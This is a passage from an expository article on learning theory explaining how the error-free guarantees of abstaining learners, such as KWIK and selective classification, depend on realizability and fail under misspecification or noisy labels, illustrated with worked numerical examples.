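# Realizability and the failure of abstention guarantees when the model class is wrong

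## Abstaining learners and the assumption that the truth is in the class

In supervised learning, an algorithm called the learner receives example inputs with their correct labels and then predicts the labels of new inputs. Most learners must predict a label for every input, but an abstaining learner may instead output "I don't know", written ⊥ in the literature. Some abstaining learners are guaranteed to be right whenever they do answer. Almost all proofs of this guarantee assume realizability, meaning that the true rule connecting inputs to labels is one of the rules the learner considers. Data can refute this assumption but can rarely confirm it. When it is false, an abstaining learner can give wrong answers with no visible sign that anything is wrong.

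El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace abstention to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, which treat the case where one already knows the probabilities behind the data. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, set a harder goal, which was to build a program from examples alone that outputs "Yes" only on true positives and "No" only on true negatives. They call a learner that produces such programs reliable, but note that reliability alone is trivial, since a program that always outputs "I don't know" never errs. A worthwhile guarantee therefore has to limit abstentions as well as forbid errors. In selective classification, where inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the limit is a minimum coverage, meaning the learner must answer at least a given share of inputs.

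### What a ban on errors is worth

Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, begins with a general practitioner whose patient has odd symptoms. Referring the patient to a specialist takes time and money, while acting on a wrong diagnosis is occasionally catastrophic. A low average error rate doesn't reassure this doctor much, because it doesn't show which patients are misdiagnosed. A diagnostic rule that errs on 1% of patients might err on exactly the 1% with the rare fatal disease. The average also applies to one particular mix of patients and may not hold for another. *Reliable prediction*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, also argues that the standard bounds of learning theory are too weak when new inputs differ from the training data and one mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe.

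In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) studies a scoring rule from recent proposals for testing language models. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1−t), where t is a stated confidence threshold. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer scores −9. A learner that answers every question and is right 95% of the time then averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 per question, while a learner that answers only 60% of the questions but never errs averages 0.60. As t approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, so the average score of a learner with any fixed error rate above zero falls without limit.

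Even with realizability, though, the option to abstain does not always help much. Jiang shows that it does not improve the best achievable worst-case score when t is at most 1/2. Above 1/2, the gain depends on the class of rules. Abstaining cuts the expected shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of order 1/(1−t) for threshold rules, but only by a constant factor for intervals, given enough data.

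When a learner's predictions decide what data it sees next, a wrong prediction can keep it from seeing the data that would correct it. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes an agent that travels repeatedly from a start to a goal along one of three paths. Each edge has a known vector of three numbers, and the cost of crossing it is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights the agent does not know. The true weights are (1, 2, 0), which makes the top path cheapest at 12, against 13 for the middle one. The agent tries the middle path first and learns that an edge with vector (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and an edge with vector (1, 0, 0) costs 1. The weights (1, 1, 1) also fit both observations, but they put the top path at 14, so an agent that acts on them takes the middle path forever and never finds out that the top one is cheaper.

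The alternative is to separate what the data determine from what they leave open. An edge with vector (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, because (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0). An edge with vector (0, 0, 1) could cost anything, so the agent has a reason to try it, and it finds the cheap path on its second trip. The deduction about (0, 1, 1) assumes that every edge's cost is a weighted sum of the entries in its vector. It can fail if some edge has an extra cost that its vector does not record.

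### Threshold rules on a line

Suppose a drug comes in whole-milligram doses from 1 to 10, and a learner predicts whether a dose helps patients. The learner considers only threshold rules of the form "doses of at least *a* milligrams help, smaller ones do not", for *a* = 1, 2, …, 11, where *a* = 11 means that no dose helps. These eleven rules are its hypothesis class, H. Some restriction of this sort is necessary. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a rule that memorizes its training sample and makes no errors there, but errs half the time on new inputs.

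Suppose the learner sees that 3 mg does not help and 6 mg does. Only the rules with a = 4, 5 and 6 agree with both observations. These three rules form the version space, the set of hypotheses in H that agree with every label so far. All three predict that doses up to 3 mg do not help and doses from 6 mg up do, but they disagree about 4 and 5 mg. A cautious learner answers where the version space is unanimous and outputs ⊥ on 4 and 5 mg.

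Realizability here means that some threshold separates the doses that help from those that don't. If so, every answer this learner gives is correct. Misspecification is the failure of realizability. Suppose the drug turns toxic at 9 mg, so that only doses from 5 to 8 mg help, which no threshold rule matches. The observations at 3 and 6 mg are unchanged, so the version space is still a = 4, 5, 6, and the learner still answers, wrongly, that 10 mg helps.

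Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define realizability a little more loosely, requiring that some rule in H have zero error on the distribution that produces the inputs. If doctors never prescribe more than 8 mg, the rule a = 5 has zero error, so the class meets this definition. This is harmless as long as the distribution doesn't change, but not if someone asks about 9 mg.

Agnostic learning drops the assumption that the truth is in the class. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, use the term for learning with virtually no assumptions about the true function. Because the learner may then be unable to get close to the truth, they compare it with the best function in some fixed class. If all ten doses are equally common, the best-in-class hypothesis, f*, is the threshold rule with a = 5, which is wrong only on 9 and 10 mg and so has an error of 20%. An agnostic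 learner is guaranteed, with high probability, to have an error of at most 20% plus a small ε. A learner can meet this guarantee and still recommend every toxic dose.

### The KWIK protocol

Li and colleagues gave the ban on errors its strictest form in the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework. A run goes as follows.

1. The learner and the environment both know H, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ.
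2. The environment picks the true function from H, as an adversary would, and keeps it secret.
3. The environment picks an input x, again as an adversary would, and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner outputs a prediction or ⊥.
5. If it predicts, the prediction must lie within ε of the true output y. A single violation makes the whole run a failure. The learner sees no label.
6. If it outputs ⊥, it gets an observation of y. This may be y itself, or y plus random noise with mean zero, or, where y is a probability, one coin flip that comes up 1 with probability y.
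7. The environment picks the next input, and so on for as long as it likes.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The total number of ⊥ outputs must be at most B(ε, δ), the KWIK bound, which should ideally be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H. The simplest noisy case is a coin with unknown bias. The learner outputs ⊥ for the first (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) flips and predicts their average from then on. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it outputs ⊥ for 185 flips.

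A PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner gets all its labeled examples at the start, drawn from a fixed distribution, and must then achieve a low error rate on that distribution. A mistake-bound learner faces adversarial inputs, as a KWIK learner does, but it answers every time, receives the label whenever it errs, and must keep its total number of mistakes small.

A learner that must never err may have to abstain many times when an adversary chooses the inputs. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider rules on n-bit strings that label exactly one string positive. A mistake-bound learner guesses "negative" until it errs once, and then it knows the rule. A KWIK learner is not allowed that error, so it may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is over a million for n = 20. Threshold rules can also force many abstentions. An adversary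 can ask about 1 mg, then 2 mg, then 3 mg, and each answer of "does not help" eliminates only one rule, so eleven rules can lead to ten abstentions. The problem is worse with a continuum of inputs. Montasser (2026) notes in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* that no abstaining learner can learn even intervals on the line from fully adversarial sequences.

Two details of the protocol look reasonable only under realizability. First, the learner gets no label after it predicts. In the noise-free case a correct prediction makes the label redundant, but if the prediction is wrong, the protocol does not reveal the error. (Sayedi and colleagues use a variant that always reveals the label.) Second, Li and colleagues want the bound on the number of ⊥ outputs to hold even when the true function lies outside H, although in that case, they write, "obviously, outputs need not be accurate".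 A KWIK learner with the wrong class must therefore stop abstaining once it reaches the bound, even if its predictions are wrong.

### The argument behind the guarantees

The protocols vary, but the reason for trusting an answer is nearly the same in all of them:

1. The true function is among the candidates that have survived the data.
2. All the surviving candidates give the same output on this input.
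3. So that output is the true one.

Rivest and Sloan argue that when all the Boolean formulas in a set agree, their common value is correct because the true formula is in the set. El-Yaniv and Wiener apply this argument to selective classification. Their learner picks any hypothesis from the version space and rejects every input on which the version space's hypotheses disagree. Its error is zero with certainty, and they prove that no other learner with that property has larger coverage. *Reliable prediction* gives an approximate version with 100 experts, one of whom is good. If all the experts with good records so far predict within ε of each other, any of their predictions is within ε of the good expert's.

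With noisy observations, the first premise holds only with high probability, and the failure probability δ covers the cases where it doesn't hold. A Bayesian learner requires agreement among hypotheses with enough posterior probability (the probability it assigns after seeing the data), rather than among all of them. If hypotheses with a combined 99% of the posterior give the same answer, that answer is right with probability at least 99%, provided the truth was drawn from the prior (the probabilities the learner started with).

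The inference is valid, and the learner can in principle check the second premise by computation. The first premise is a claim about the world. It requires that the true function was among the initial candidates and that no observation has since ruled it out.

### Three ways to lose the truth

Under misspecification, the model class does not contain the truth, as with the drug that turns toxic at 9 mg. This is probably usual in practice. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the running example of predicting which papayas taste good, and ask whether anyone can guarantee that a rectangle in the space of color and hardness determines which ones do.

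Corrupted labels can eliminate the true rule even when the class contains it at the start. Suppose the threshold a = 5 is correct, but a clerk records a patient on 7 mg as not helped. That record eliminates every rule with a ≤ 7, including the true one, and a learner with no other data now answers that 5, 6 and 7 mg do nothing. The guarantee fails because the labels are noisier than the learner's assumptions allow. The KWIK coin learner can handle random flips because its assumptions include them.

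Corruption can be hard to tell from misspecification from the data alone, since either can produce a sample that no hypothesis fits. For classes of moderate complexity, Kearns and colleagues show that an efficient agnostic learner yields an efficient learner that tolerates malicious errors at a rate proportional to ε, because both tasks amount to finding the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples. However, a learner should overrule an odd label when labels are corrupted, whereas under misspecification that label may be the only correct information it gets about 9 mg.

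A Bayesian learner can also rule out the truth through its prior. Its hypotheses are whole probability distributions over the data, so a prior can give weight to the right threshold and still exclude the true distribution by misjudging how often patients recover by chance. Bayes' rule multiplies prior weight by likelihood, so a hypothesis with zero prior weight stays at zero however much data arrives. In a continuous family, each single distribution usually has zero weight, so the condition is instead that the true distribution lies in the prior's support, meaning that every neighborhood of it has positive weight.

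Theorists have known about this gap from the beginning. Li and colleagues closed their paper by listing the unrealizable case as an open problem, and Balsubramani remarks that the no-errors requirement does not make sense in that case unless it is relaxed. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops the requirement and instead bounds regret, the learner's excess loss over the best alternative in hindsight. Realizability is still a common assumption. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) assumes that the target is in the class, and Montasser reports that earlier work on the same problem mostly did too. Montasser's own algorithm allows arbitrary labels. It guarantees that expected mistakes exceed those of the best hypothesis in H by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which is much weaker than guaranteeing no mistakes.

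## How a KWIK guarantee uses the assumption, and how it fails without it

The simplest KWIK learner for a finite class is the enumeration algorithm of Li and colleagues, which applies the cautious learner's method from the drug-dose example to any finite H. It requires noise-free labels. The algorithm guarantees a limited number of abstentions and no wrong answers, but only the guarantee against wrong answers depends on realizability.

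### The enumeration algorithm and its proof

The learner keeps a version space V, which starts out equal to H. On each input x it does the following.

1. It computes L, the set of outputs that the hypotheses in V give for x.
2. If L is empty, no hypothesis is left, and the learner concludes that the true function was never in H.
3. If L contains exactly one output, the learner predicts that output.
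4. If L contains two or more outputs, the learner outputs ⊥, receives the true label y, and deletes from V every hypothesis h with h(x) ≠ y.

The learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It outputs ⊥ only when two hypotheses in V disagree about x. They can't both match the label, so each abstention removes at least one hypothesis from V. After |H| − 1 abstentions, V has at most one hypothesis left, so the learner can't abstain again.

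The proof that the learner never answers wrongly is the argument from surviving candidates, in three lines:

1. The true function h* is in H, so it is in V at the start.
2. The learner deletes only hypotheses that contradict a label. Every label equals h*(x), so h* stays in V.
3. When the learner predicts, all of V agrees about x. Since h* is in V, the common output is h*(x), which is the true label.

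Line 1 is the one that requires the true function to be in H. Line 2 also requires correct labels, and incorrect labels cause a separate problem.

Balsubramani gives the same proof in a different order. The proof starts from the claim that the optimal hypothesis always stays in V and every prediction agrees with it, then uses realizability to conclude that the predictions are the true labels. But the starting claim also needs realizability. Without it, the best-in-class hypothesis, f*, gets some labels wrong, and any of those labels can eliminate it from V, so the learner's predictions need not agree with f*.

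This can happen with the drug that helps only at doses from 5 to 8 mg. Suppose the first question is about 9 mg. The eleven threshold rules disagree, so the learner abstains and sees the label "does not help". This one label leaves only a = 10 and a = 11, eliminating f* (a = 5). The learner now answers that 5, 6, 7 and 8 mg do not help. If someone asks about 10 mg, it abstains once more and settles on a = 11, the rule that no dose helps. That rule is wrong on four of the ten doses, while f* is wrong on two. Which mistakes the learner makes depends on the order of the questions. If the first question had been about 6 mg, the label would have eliminated every rule with a > 6 instead, and the learner would have ended up recommending the toxic doses.

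### The learner stops asking on schedule

The proof of the abstention bound does not use h*, because each ⊥ shrinks V whatever the label is and wherever it came from. Li and colleagues require the bound to hold even when the target is outside H, although they do not require accurate outputs in that case. The enumeration algorithm therefore meets this requirement without modification.

The paper's own union algorithm relies on this requirement. The algorithm handles a truth that may lie in any of k classes by running one KWIK learner per class. It abstains whenever one of these learners abstains or two of them disagree, and it drops any learner whose prediction turns out wrong. If the truth lies in only one of the classes, all the other learners are working with the wrong class, and if one of them abstained forever, the union algorithm would too. Because the requirement holds each learner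 to its own bound, the union algorithm's abstentions number at most the sum of the k bounds plus k − 1 for the disagreements. The requirement makes it possible to combine learners, but it also forces a learner with the wrong class to eventually stop abstaining.

The smallest example has two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1". They disagree about the first input, so the learner abstains. Suppose the label is 0. The learner eliminates "always 1", has used its single permitted abstention, and answers 0 to every later input. If the true function is 0 on that first input and 1 everywhere else, the learner will get the next million new inputs wrong while staying within its KWIK bound.

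In a second example, let H be all straight lines and let the true function be x². The learner can't list its hypotheses because H is infinite. However, Balsubramani describes an algorithm for noise-free linear regression that reaches the same conclusions by linear algebra. It predicts when the new input is a linear combination of inputs with known outputs, and otherwise abstains. A line has two unknowns, its slope and its intercept, so the algorithm abstains at most twice. It abstains at x = 0 and receives 0, then abstains at x = 1 and receives 1. Only the line y = x passes through both points, so at x = 10 the learner predicts 10 instead of abstaining, although the true value is 100.

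If the two labels come from inputs a and b, the learner's line differs from x² by (x − a)(x − b). With labels at 0 and 1, the error never exceeds 0.25 between those points, but it is 90 at x = 10 and 9,900 at x = 100. With labels at 9 and 11, the learner is off by only 1 at x = 10, but it predicts −99 at x = 0, where the truth is 0. The learner does not output ⊥ at any of these inputs. Whether it abstains does not depend on how far an input lies from the data, because distance would not matter if the truth were a line.

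A restrictive class is attractive because it allows far fewer abstentions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. A fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present and another, the peacemaker, is absent. With 20 patrons there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the enumeration algorithm abstains at most 379 times. Their memorization algorithm abstains the first time it sees each group of patrons and repeats the recorded answer whenever that group returns. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible groups, so it may abstain that many times.

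Suppose the bar has a second instigator. If a fight breaks out on an evening when only Ann and Dan are there, the enumeration learner keeps only the hypotheses in which Ann or Dan is the instigator. All of these predict no fight when only Bea and Eve are there, so if Bea is the second instigator, the learner makes a wrong prediction after one abstention. The memorization algorithm avoids this error because it assumes only that the same group always produces the same result. Its hypothesis class is in effect the set of all functions, so realizability is automatic, but it cannot predict the result for a group it has not seen.

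### No label follows an answer

A learner that stops abstaining also stops receiving labels, and no algorithm can avoid this within the protocol. Suppose a deterministic learner meets the KWIK conditions for a noise-free class H and runs on a fixed sequence of inputs, with some h in H as the truth. It abstains on a limited number of inputs and answers the rest. If the truth is changed in any way on the inputs where the learner never abstained, the learner still receives the same labels. It therefore gives the same answers, which are now wrong wherever the truth changed.

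The noisy coin learner has the same weakness, because its hypothesis class contains only coins whose bias stays constant. If someone swaps the coin after the learner has stopped abstaining, the learner never sees another flip, so it cannot detect the swap.

Some related protocols hide only some of the learner's errors. In apple tasting, the learner receives the true label when it predicts 1 and nothing when it predicts 0, so it never finds out when a prediction of 0 was wrong. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner also chooses the order of the inputs. Its criterion for success is much weaker than KWIK's. The number of mistakes need only grow more slowly than the number of inputs, and when the truth lies outside the class, the learner only has to do about as well as the best hypothesis in the class.

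Other protocols, such as Sayedi and colleagues' variant, reveal every label. The extra labels are redundant for the enumeration algorithm only under realizability. In the example with two constant hypotheses, the learner would see a label of 1 after its first wrong answer. That label contradicts the only remaining hypothesis, so the learner would know after one mistake that its class was wrong.

Sayedi and colleagues use the extra labels to reduce abstentions. Their relaxed enumeration algorithm gives the majority answer of the version space when the minority is small enough, so a mistake eliminates the whole majority. If the user tolerates k mistakes, the learner abstains at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) times. For a million hypotheses and one tolerated mistake, the bound is 2,000 abstentions instead of 999,999. The limit of k mistakes again depends on the true hypothesis being in H.

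In many applications the missing labels are available, but the KWIK protocol doesn't use them. The agent in the path example observes the cost of every edge it crosses, including edges whose cost it had already deduced, so it could compare the observed cost with the deduced one. That would catch underestimates, which draw the agent onto an edge. Overestimates would be harder to catch, because the agent has no reason to cross an edge it believes is expensive.

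### The check for an empty version space

With two possible labels, step 2 of the enumeration algorithm never applies, so it does not guard against this. It requires an empty version space, which proves that the truth is not in H if the labels are correct. *Concept Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, describes an empty version space as the case where no hypothesis in H is consistent with the training examples, but the learner in those notes receives a label for every example. A KWIK learner receives labels only where its surviving hypotheses disagree, so with two possible labels its version space never becomes empty.

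If the hypotheses in V disagree about x and the only labels are 0 and 1, at least one hypothesis predicts each label. Whichever label arrives, some hypothesis matches it and survives, so V never becomes empty, regardless of the true function. The check is therefore unnecessary for binary labels, and Balsubramani's pseudocode for that case omits it. The pseudocode stops when one hypothesis remains. This can happen even if H doesn't contain the target, although the lecture notes treat it as a sign that the learner has found the target exactly.

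With more than two possible outputs, the check can work, but only if the learner abstains on an input whose true label lies outside L, where every surviving hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the drug study records three outcomes, "helps", "does nothing" and "harms", while the threshold rules still predict only the first two. If the first question is about 9 mg, the rules disagree, so the learner abstains and receives the label "harms". No rule predicts that label, so V is empty immediately. If the first question is about 6 mg, the label "helps" leaves only rules with a ≤ 6. These all predict that 9 mg helps, so the learner predicts "helps" for 9 mg and never receives the label that would have emptied V.

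Real-valued outputs make it more likely, but not certain, that the labels will contradict the assumption that the target is in H. Li and colleagues describe a learner for functions that give the distance from each point of the plane to an unknown point c. Each label places c on a circle. Two circles usually leave two candidates for c, and a third label picks one of them. Li and colleagues note in passing that the first two circles must intersect if the target is in H.

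Suppose the true function is instead distance along a street grid, measured from (0, 0). The learner abstains at (1, 0) and at (0, 1) and receives the label 1 both times. The two circles meet at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so these are the candidates. What happens next depends on the third input:

| Third input | Predictions of the two candidates | True label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 and about 3.61 | 7 | The learner abstains, and the label leaves V empty |
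| (5, 0) | 5 and about 4.12 | 5 | The learner abstains, settles on (0, 0) and never abstains again |
| (2, −1) | about 2.24 from both | 3 | The learner answers 2.24, wrongly, and receives no label |

In the second case, the learner will later answer 5 at (3, 4), where the truth is 7. The choice of third question therefore determines whether the observations reveal that the model class is wrong.

Straight lines never trigger the check, even though their outputs are real numbers. While the learner is unsure about x, the remaining lines take every possible value there, so any label fits one of them. After the second label, exactly one line is left and the learner stops asking. The check can be triggered only if the class rules out some labels while the learner is still asking.

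Li and colleagues say what an empty version space means, but not what the learner should output after detecting one. The cautious choice is to output ⊥ on every later input. If the run is long enough, this breaks the abstention bound, which is required to hold even when the truth is outside H. To keep the bound, the learner would eventually have to give answers that no remaining hypothesis supports.

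### Abstaining at random to get labels

A learner can still find its errors under KWIK's feedback rule if it is allowed to keep abstaining indefinitely. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) consider a device such as a smart speaker that runs a small model and can send hard requests to an accurate model in the cloud. The device abstains by sending a request, which uses time and battery power, and it learns the right answer only for the requests it sends. Gangrade and colleagues describe KWIK as "essentially realisable" because it relies on one abstention at an input being enough to settle what to answer there from then on.

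Their hypotheses may themselves output ⊥, and the class includes one that always does. That hypothesis never makes a mistake, so the class contains an error-free member whatever the truth is. This repairs line 1 of the proof. However, no label can eliminate the hypothesis that always abstains, so the surviving hypotheses can all agree only on ⊥. Whenever the learner gives a real answer, at least one surviving hypothesis has output ⊥, and the answer may be wrong.

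The learner limits these mistakes by spot checks. When the surviving hypotheses disagree, it abstains with a fixed probability p and uses the label to delete every hypothesis that would have answered wrongly. Otherwise it gives an answer that at least one surviving hypothesis predicts. A hypothesis that keeps making errors has probability p of being deleted each time. With p = 0.05, its chance of surviving 90 errors is about 1%.

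Gangrade and colleagues compare the learner with the error-free hypothesis that abstains least in hindsight. With ten hypotheses, a million rounds and p = 0.05, their theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the learner makes at most about 10,800 mistakes and abstains at most about 50,600 times more than that hypothesis. Raising p makes checks more frequent, which reduces mistakes but adds abstentions. Over T rounds, the learner can keep both mistakes and excess abstentions to roughly √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the class. It can also trade one for the other, but if mistakes grow like T^μ, worst-case excess abstentions must grow at least about as fast as T^(1−μ), even when the data come from a fixed distribution.

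*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about learning decision rules when outcomes are visible only for some decisions. A deterministic starting rule can produce data that never lead to the best rule, even when the best rule is deterministic, so the learner has to make some decisions at random while learning.

Random checks are incompatible with a KWIK bound, though, because each check uses an abstention and the bound sets a fixed limit on abstentions. Once the learner reaches that limit, it can no longer detect when its answers are wrong. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) call the need for an exact representation a major limitation of KWIK, and relax the accuracy requirement instead.

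## KWIK learning when every hypothesis is slightly wrong

Li and colleagues put the unrealizable case first on their list of open problems, and in a footnote they sketch a partial solution for finite classes. At least one hypothesis in H has to be close to the true function on every input, but none has to match it exactly. The approximation error, D, is the largest gap, over all inputs, between the true function and the hypothesis in H closest to it. Realizability is the case D = 0.

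D depends on which inputs are possible. Suppose again that H is all straight lines and the truth is x². If inputs lie between 0 and 1, the closest line is x − 0.125, whose largest error is 0.125, so D = 0.125. If inputs lie between 0 and 10, the closest line is 10x − 12.5, and D = 12.5. If inputs can be any number, the gap between x² and any line grows without limit, so D is infinite.

### Enumeration with a tolerance

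The footnote algorithm still requires noise-free labels. It takes a tolerance ε and keeps a set V of hypotheses, initially equal to H. On each input x it does the following.

1. It computes what every hypothesis in V predicts for x, and the span of these predictions (the largest minus the smallest).
2. If the span is more than 2ε, it outputs ⊥, receives the label y, and deletes every hypothesis whose prediction is more than ε away from y.
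3. Otherwise it answers with the midpoint between the largest and the smallest prediction.

With ε = 0 this algorithm is plain enumeration, and its bound on abstentions is the same for any ε. Two predictions more than 2ε apart can't both lie within ε of y, so each ⊥ deletes at least one hypothesis, and the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. The bound holds whatever the true function is.

The accuracy guarantee requires D ≤ ε. The closest hypothesis, h°, predicts every label to within D, and therefore to within ε, so it always stays in V. The learner answers only when all the predictions in V fit in an interval of length 2ε. Its answer is the midpoint of that interval, which is within ε of h°'s prediction. That prediction is within D of the truth, so the answer is off by at most ε + D. A learner that knows D can set ε = D and be off by at most 2D.

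For example, suppose a courier charges 20 euros per parcel, plus 1 euro for some addresses. The learner considers only two hypotheses, a flat rate of 20 euros and a rate of 3 euros per kilogram. The flat rate is never off by more than 1 euro, so D = 1. Let ε = 1. For a 7 kg parcel to an address with the surcharge, the hypotheses predict 20 and 21 euros, and the learner answers 20.50, which is off by 50 cents. For a 30 kg parcel, they predict 20 and 90 euros, so the learner abstains. The label, 20 or 21, eliminates the per-kilogram rate, and from then on the learner is never off by more than 1 euro.

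### The learner has to know D

Now let ε be 0.4, with the same courier and two hypotheses. The 7 kg parcel comes first. The predictions of 20 and 21 are more than 0.8 apart, so the learner abstains and sees the true price of 21 euros. The flat rate is off by 1, more than the tolerance, so the learner deletes it. The rate per kilogram happens to match exactly and is now the only hypothesis left, so the learner never abstains again and never sees the label that would correct it. For the 30 kg parcel it answers 90 euros, when the price is 20 or 21.

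A small underestimate of D can therefore cause a much larger error. Here, an underestimate of 60 cents leads to an error of about 70 euros, and the error would be larger for a heavier parcel. An overestimate does not break the guarantee, but it makes the answers less accurate. With ε = 35, the learner would consider predictions of 20 and 90 close enough together and would answer 55.

Data can show that ε is too small, but not that it is large enough. If V becomes empty, no hypothesis is within ε of all the labels, so D must be greater than ε, and the learner could start again with a larger tolerance. But V may never become empty, as in the courier example. D is a maximum over all inputs, so the observed labels give only a lower limit on it, and the function may be much further from H at an input that hasn't been labeled. An upper limit has to come from outside knowledge, such as the highest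 surcharge on a price list. This is a weaker assumption than realizability, but the learner still can't check it from the data.

### Better than 2D can be impossible

For some classes, no learner can get its error close to D, even though the best hypothesis in H is never off by more than D.

Let H contain two constant functions, −D and +D, and let the environment keep presenting inputs that the learner has not seen before. Whenever the learner abstains, the label is 0. This label is exactly D away from both hypotheses, so it eliminates neither. Suppose the learner eventually answers at some input x. Two possibilities for the true function remain:

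- It is +2D at x and 0 everywhere else, in which case the hypothesis +D is never more than D away from it.
- It is −2D at x and 0 everywhere else, in which case the hypothesis −D is never more than D away from it.

The two possible values at x are 4D apart, so any answer is at least 2D away from one of them. A learner that guarantees an error below 2D must abstain forever. The footnote algorithm with ε = D does as well as possible here. The two predictions are exactly 2D apart, so it answers 0 every time and is never off by more than 2D.

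A learner can't escape this by abstaining at random. Suppose it abstains at most 100 times in a million inputs when all labels are 0. Then at some input its chance of abstaining is at most 1 in 10,000. An environment designed with knowledge of the algorithm can make the true value at that input +2D or −2D. For at least one of these choices, the learner is off by at least 2D with probability nearly one half.

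The learner's choice between abstaining forever and accepting errors of 2D depends on the penalty for each. *Online Learning with Abstention* points out that a KWIK learner that also received a label in every round would be the special case in which the penalty is infinite for an error and finite for an abstention. If errors of 2D count as errors, endless abstention is the better choice under these penalties, even though it is useless. If the penalty for errors were finite, answering would eventually lead to a lower total penalty than abstaining.

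### Planning with an imperfect model

Szita and Szepesvári developed their agnostic version of KWIK for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience which actions bring rewards. Many of these agents learn a model that predicts the results of actions, then use it to plan. Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient agnostic model learner still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. They also find that agnostic learning can be substantially slower than standard KWIK learning, even for simple problems.

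A simplified case shows why the first result is plausible. An agent has a complete map of a maze and makes repeated journeys of T steps. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. A KWIK learner either predicts the reward to within an error e or outputs ⊥, in which case the agent assumes the maximum reward, 1. The agent then takes the journey with the highest total of predicted and assumed rewards.

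If that journey includes a ⊥ step, the agent takes the step and the learner gets a label. This can happen on at most B journeys, where B is the KWIK bound. On every other journey, the learner has predicted all the rewards, so the agent receives at least the planned total minus eT. That planned total is at least as high as the best journey's planned total, which is at least the best journey's true total minus eT. The agent therefore falls short of the best journey by at most 2eT.

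This argument does not require e to be arbitrarily small. With D = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the footnote algorithm gives e = 0.02, and on journeys of 50 steps the agent loses at most 2 points out of 50. Under realizability, a smaller ε could make this loss as small as we like, but here setting ε below 0.01 would break the guarantee. The bound on the loss also grows with the length of the journey.

*Agnostic System Identification* (2012) also studies planning with a learned model of a system. It aims for small regret relative to any other policy, measured by expected cost in the real system.

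### A slowdown with one unknown number

The second finding, that learning can be slower, holds even for a class with one unknown weight. Let H be the functions wx, with w between −100 and 100, and let inputs x be greater than 0 and at most 1. If the true function is in H, a single label determines w, so the learner abstains at most once.

Suppose D = 0.01. A label y at input x means only that w is within 0.01/x of y/x. If x is 0.001, w can lie anywhere in an interval of width 20. The footnote algorithm keeps every w whose prediction at x is within ε of the label, so at a later input x′ the remaining predictions can span 2εx′/x. That is more than 2ε whenever x′ is larger than x, so an environment that keeps presenting slightly larger inputs can make the algorithm abstain without limit. H is infinite, so the bound of |H| − 1 abstentions no longer rules this out.

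A learner that knows D can do better by deleting every w whose prediction is more than D away from a label, while still answering whenever the span is at most 2ε. The closest hypothesis always survives, so the answers are still off by at most ε + D. The remaining predictions at x′ now span at most 2Dx′/x, so after its first label this learner abstains only if x′ is more than ε/D times as large as every input with a label so far. The environment can start with a tiny input and make each new one just large enough to force another abstention. The number of abstentions depends on how far ε is above D:

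| Tolerance ε | Guaranteed error ε + D | Most abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 13 |
| 0.011 | 0.021 | 96 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | no limit |

In the last row, the learner abstains on every input in a sequence approaching 1 (0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on). Any other algorithm guaranteed to meet the same error limit must also abstain on these inputs. If all the labels are 0, the true value at the new input may lie D above the highest remaining prediction or D below the lowest, and no single answer is within the error limit of both. A learner can therefore get near an error of 2D only by abstaining many more times.

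### Extrapolation multiplies the error

With two unknown weights, a learner that ignores D can make much larger errors. Let H be all functions that multiply the two entries of an input by fixed weights and add the results. The noise-free regression algorithm from the last section answers whenever a new input is a linear combination of inputs with labels. Suppose the environment presents (1, 0) and then (1, 0.01). The learner abstains on both and can then answer everywhere. For the input (0, 1) it uses the identity

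(0, 1) = 100 × (1, 0.01) − 100 × (1, 0),

so its answer is 100 times the difference between the two labels.

This answer is correct if the truth is exactly linear. But if the truth is only within D of a linear function, one label can be D too high and the other D too low. Their difference is off by 2D, which puts the answer 200D away from the linear function's value. The truth at (0, 1) can differ from that value by another D in the opposite direction, for a total error of 201D. If the second input had been (1, 0.001), the error could have reached 2,001D.

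A learner with a tolerance of D would abstain at (0, 1), because the weights that fit both labels to within D give predictions there that span a range of 400D. It would avoid the large error by requesting one more label.

A learner that can choose its own questions avoids the problem more easily. If it asks about (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can predict the value at (1, 0.01) by adding the first label to a hundredth of the second. That prediction is off by at most D + 0.01D + D = 2.01D.

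### Trying a few well-chosen actions

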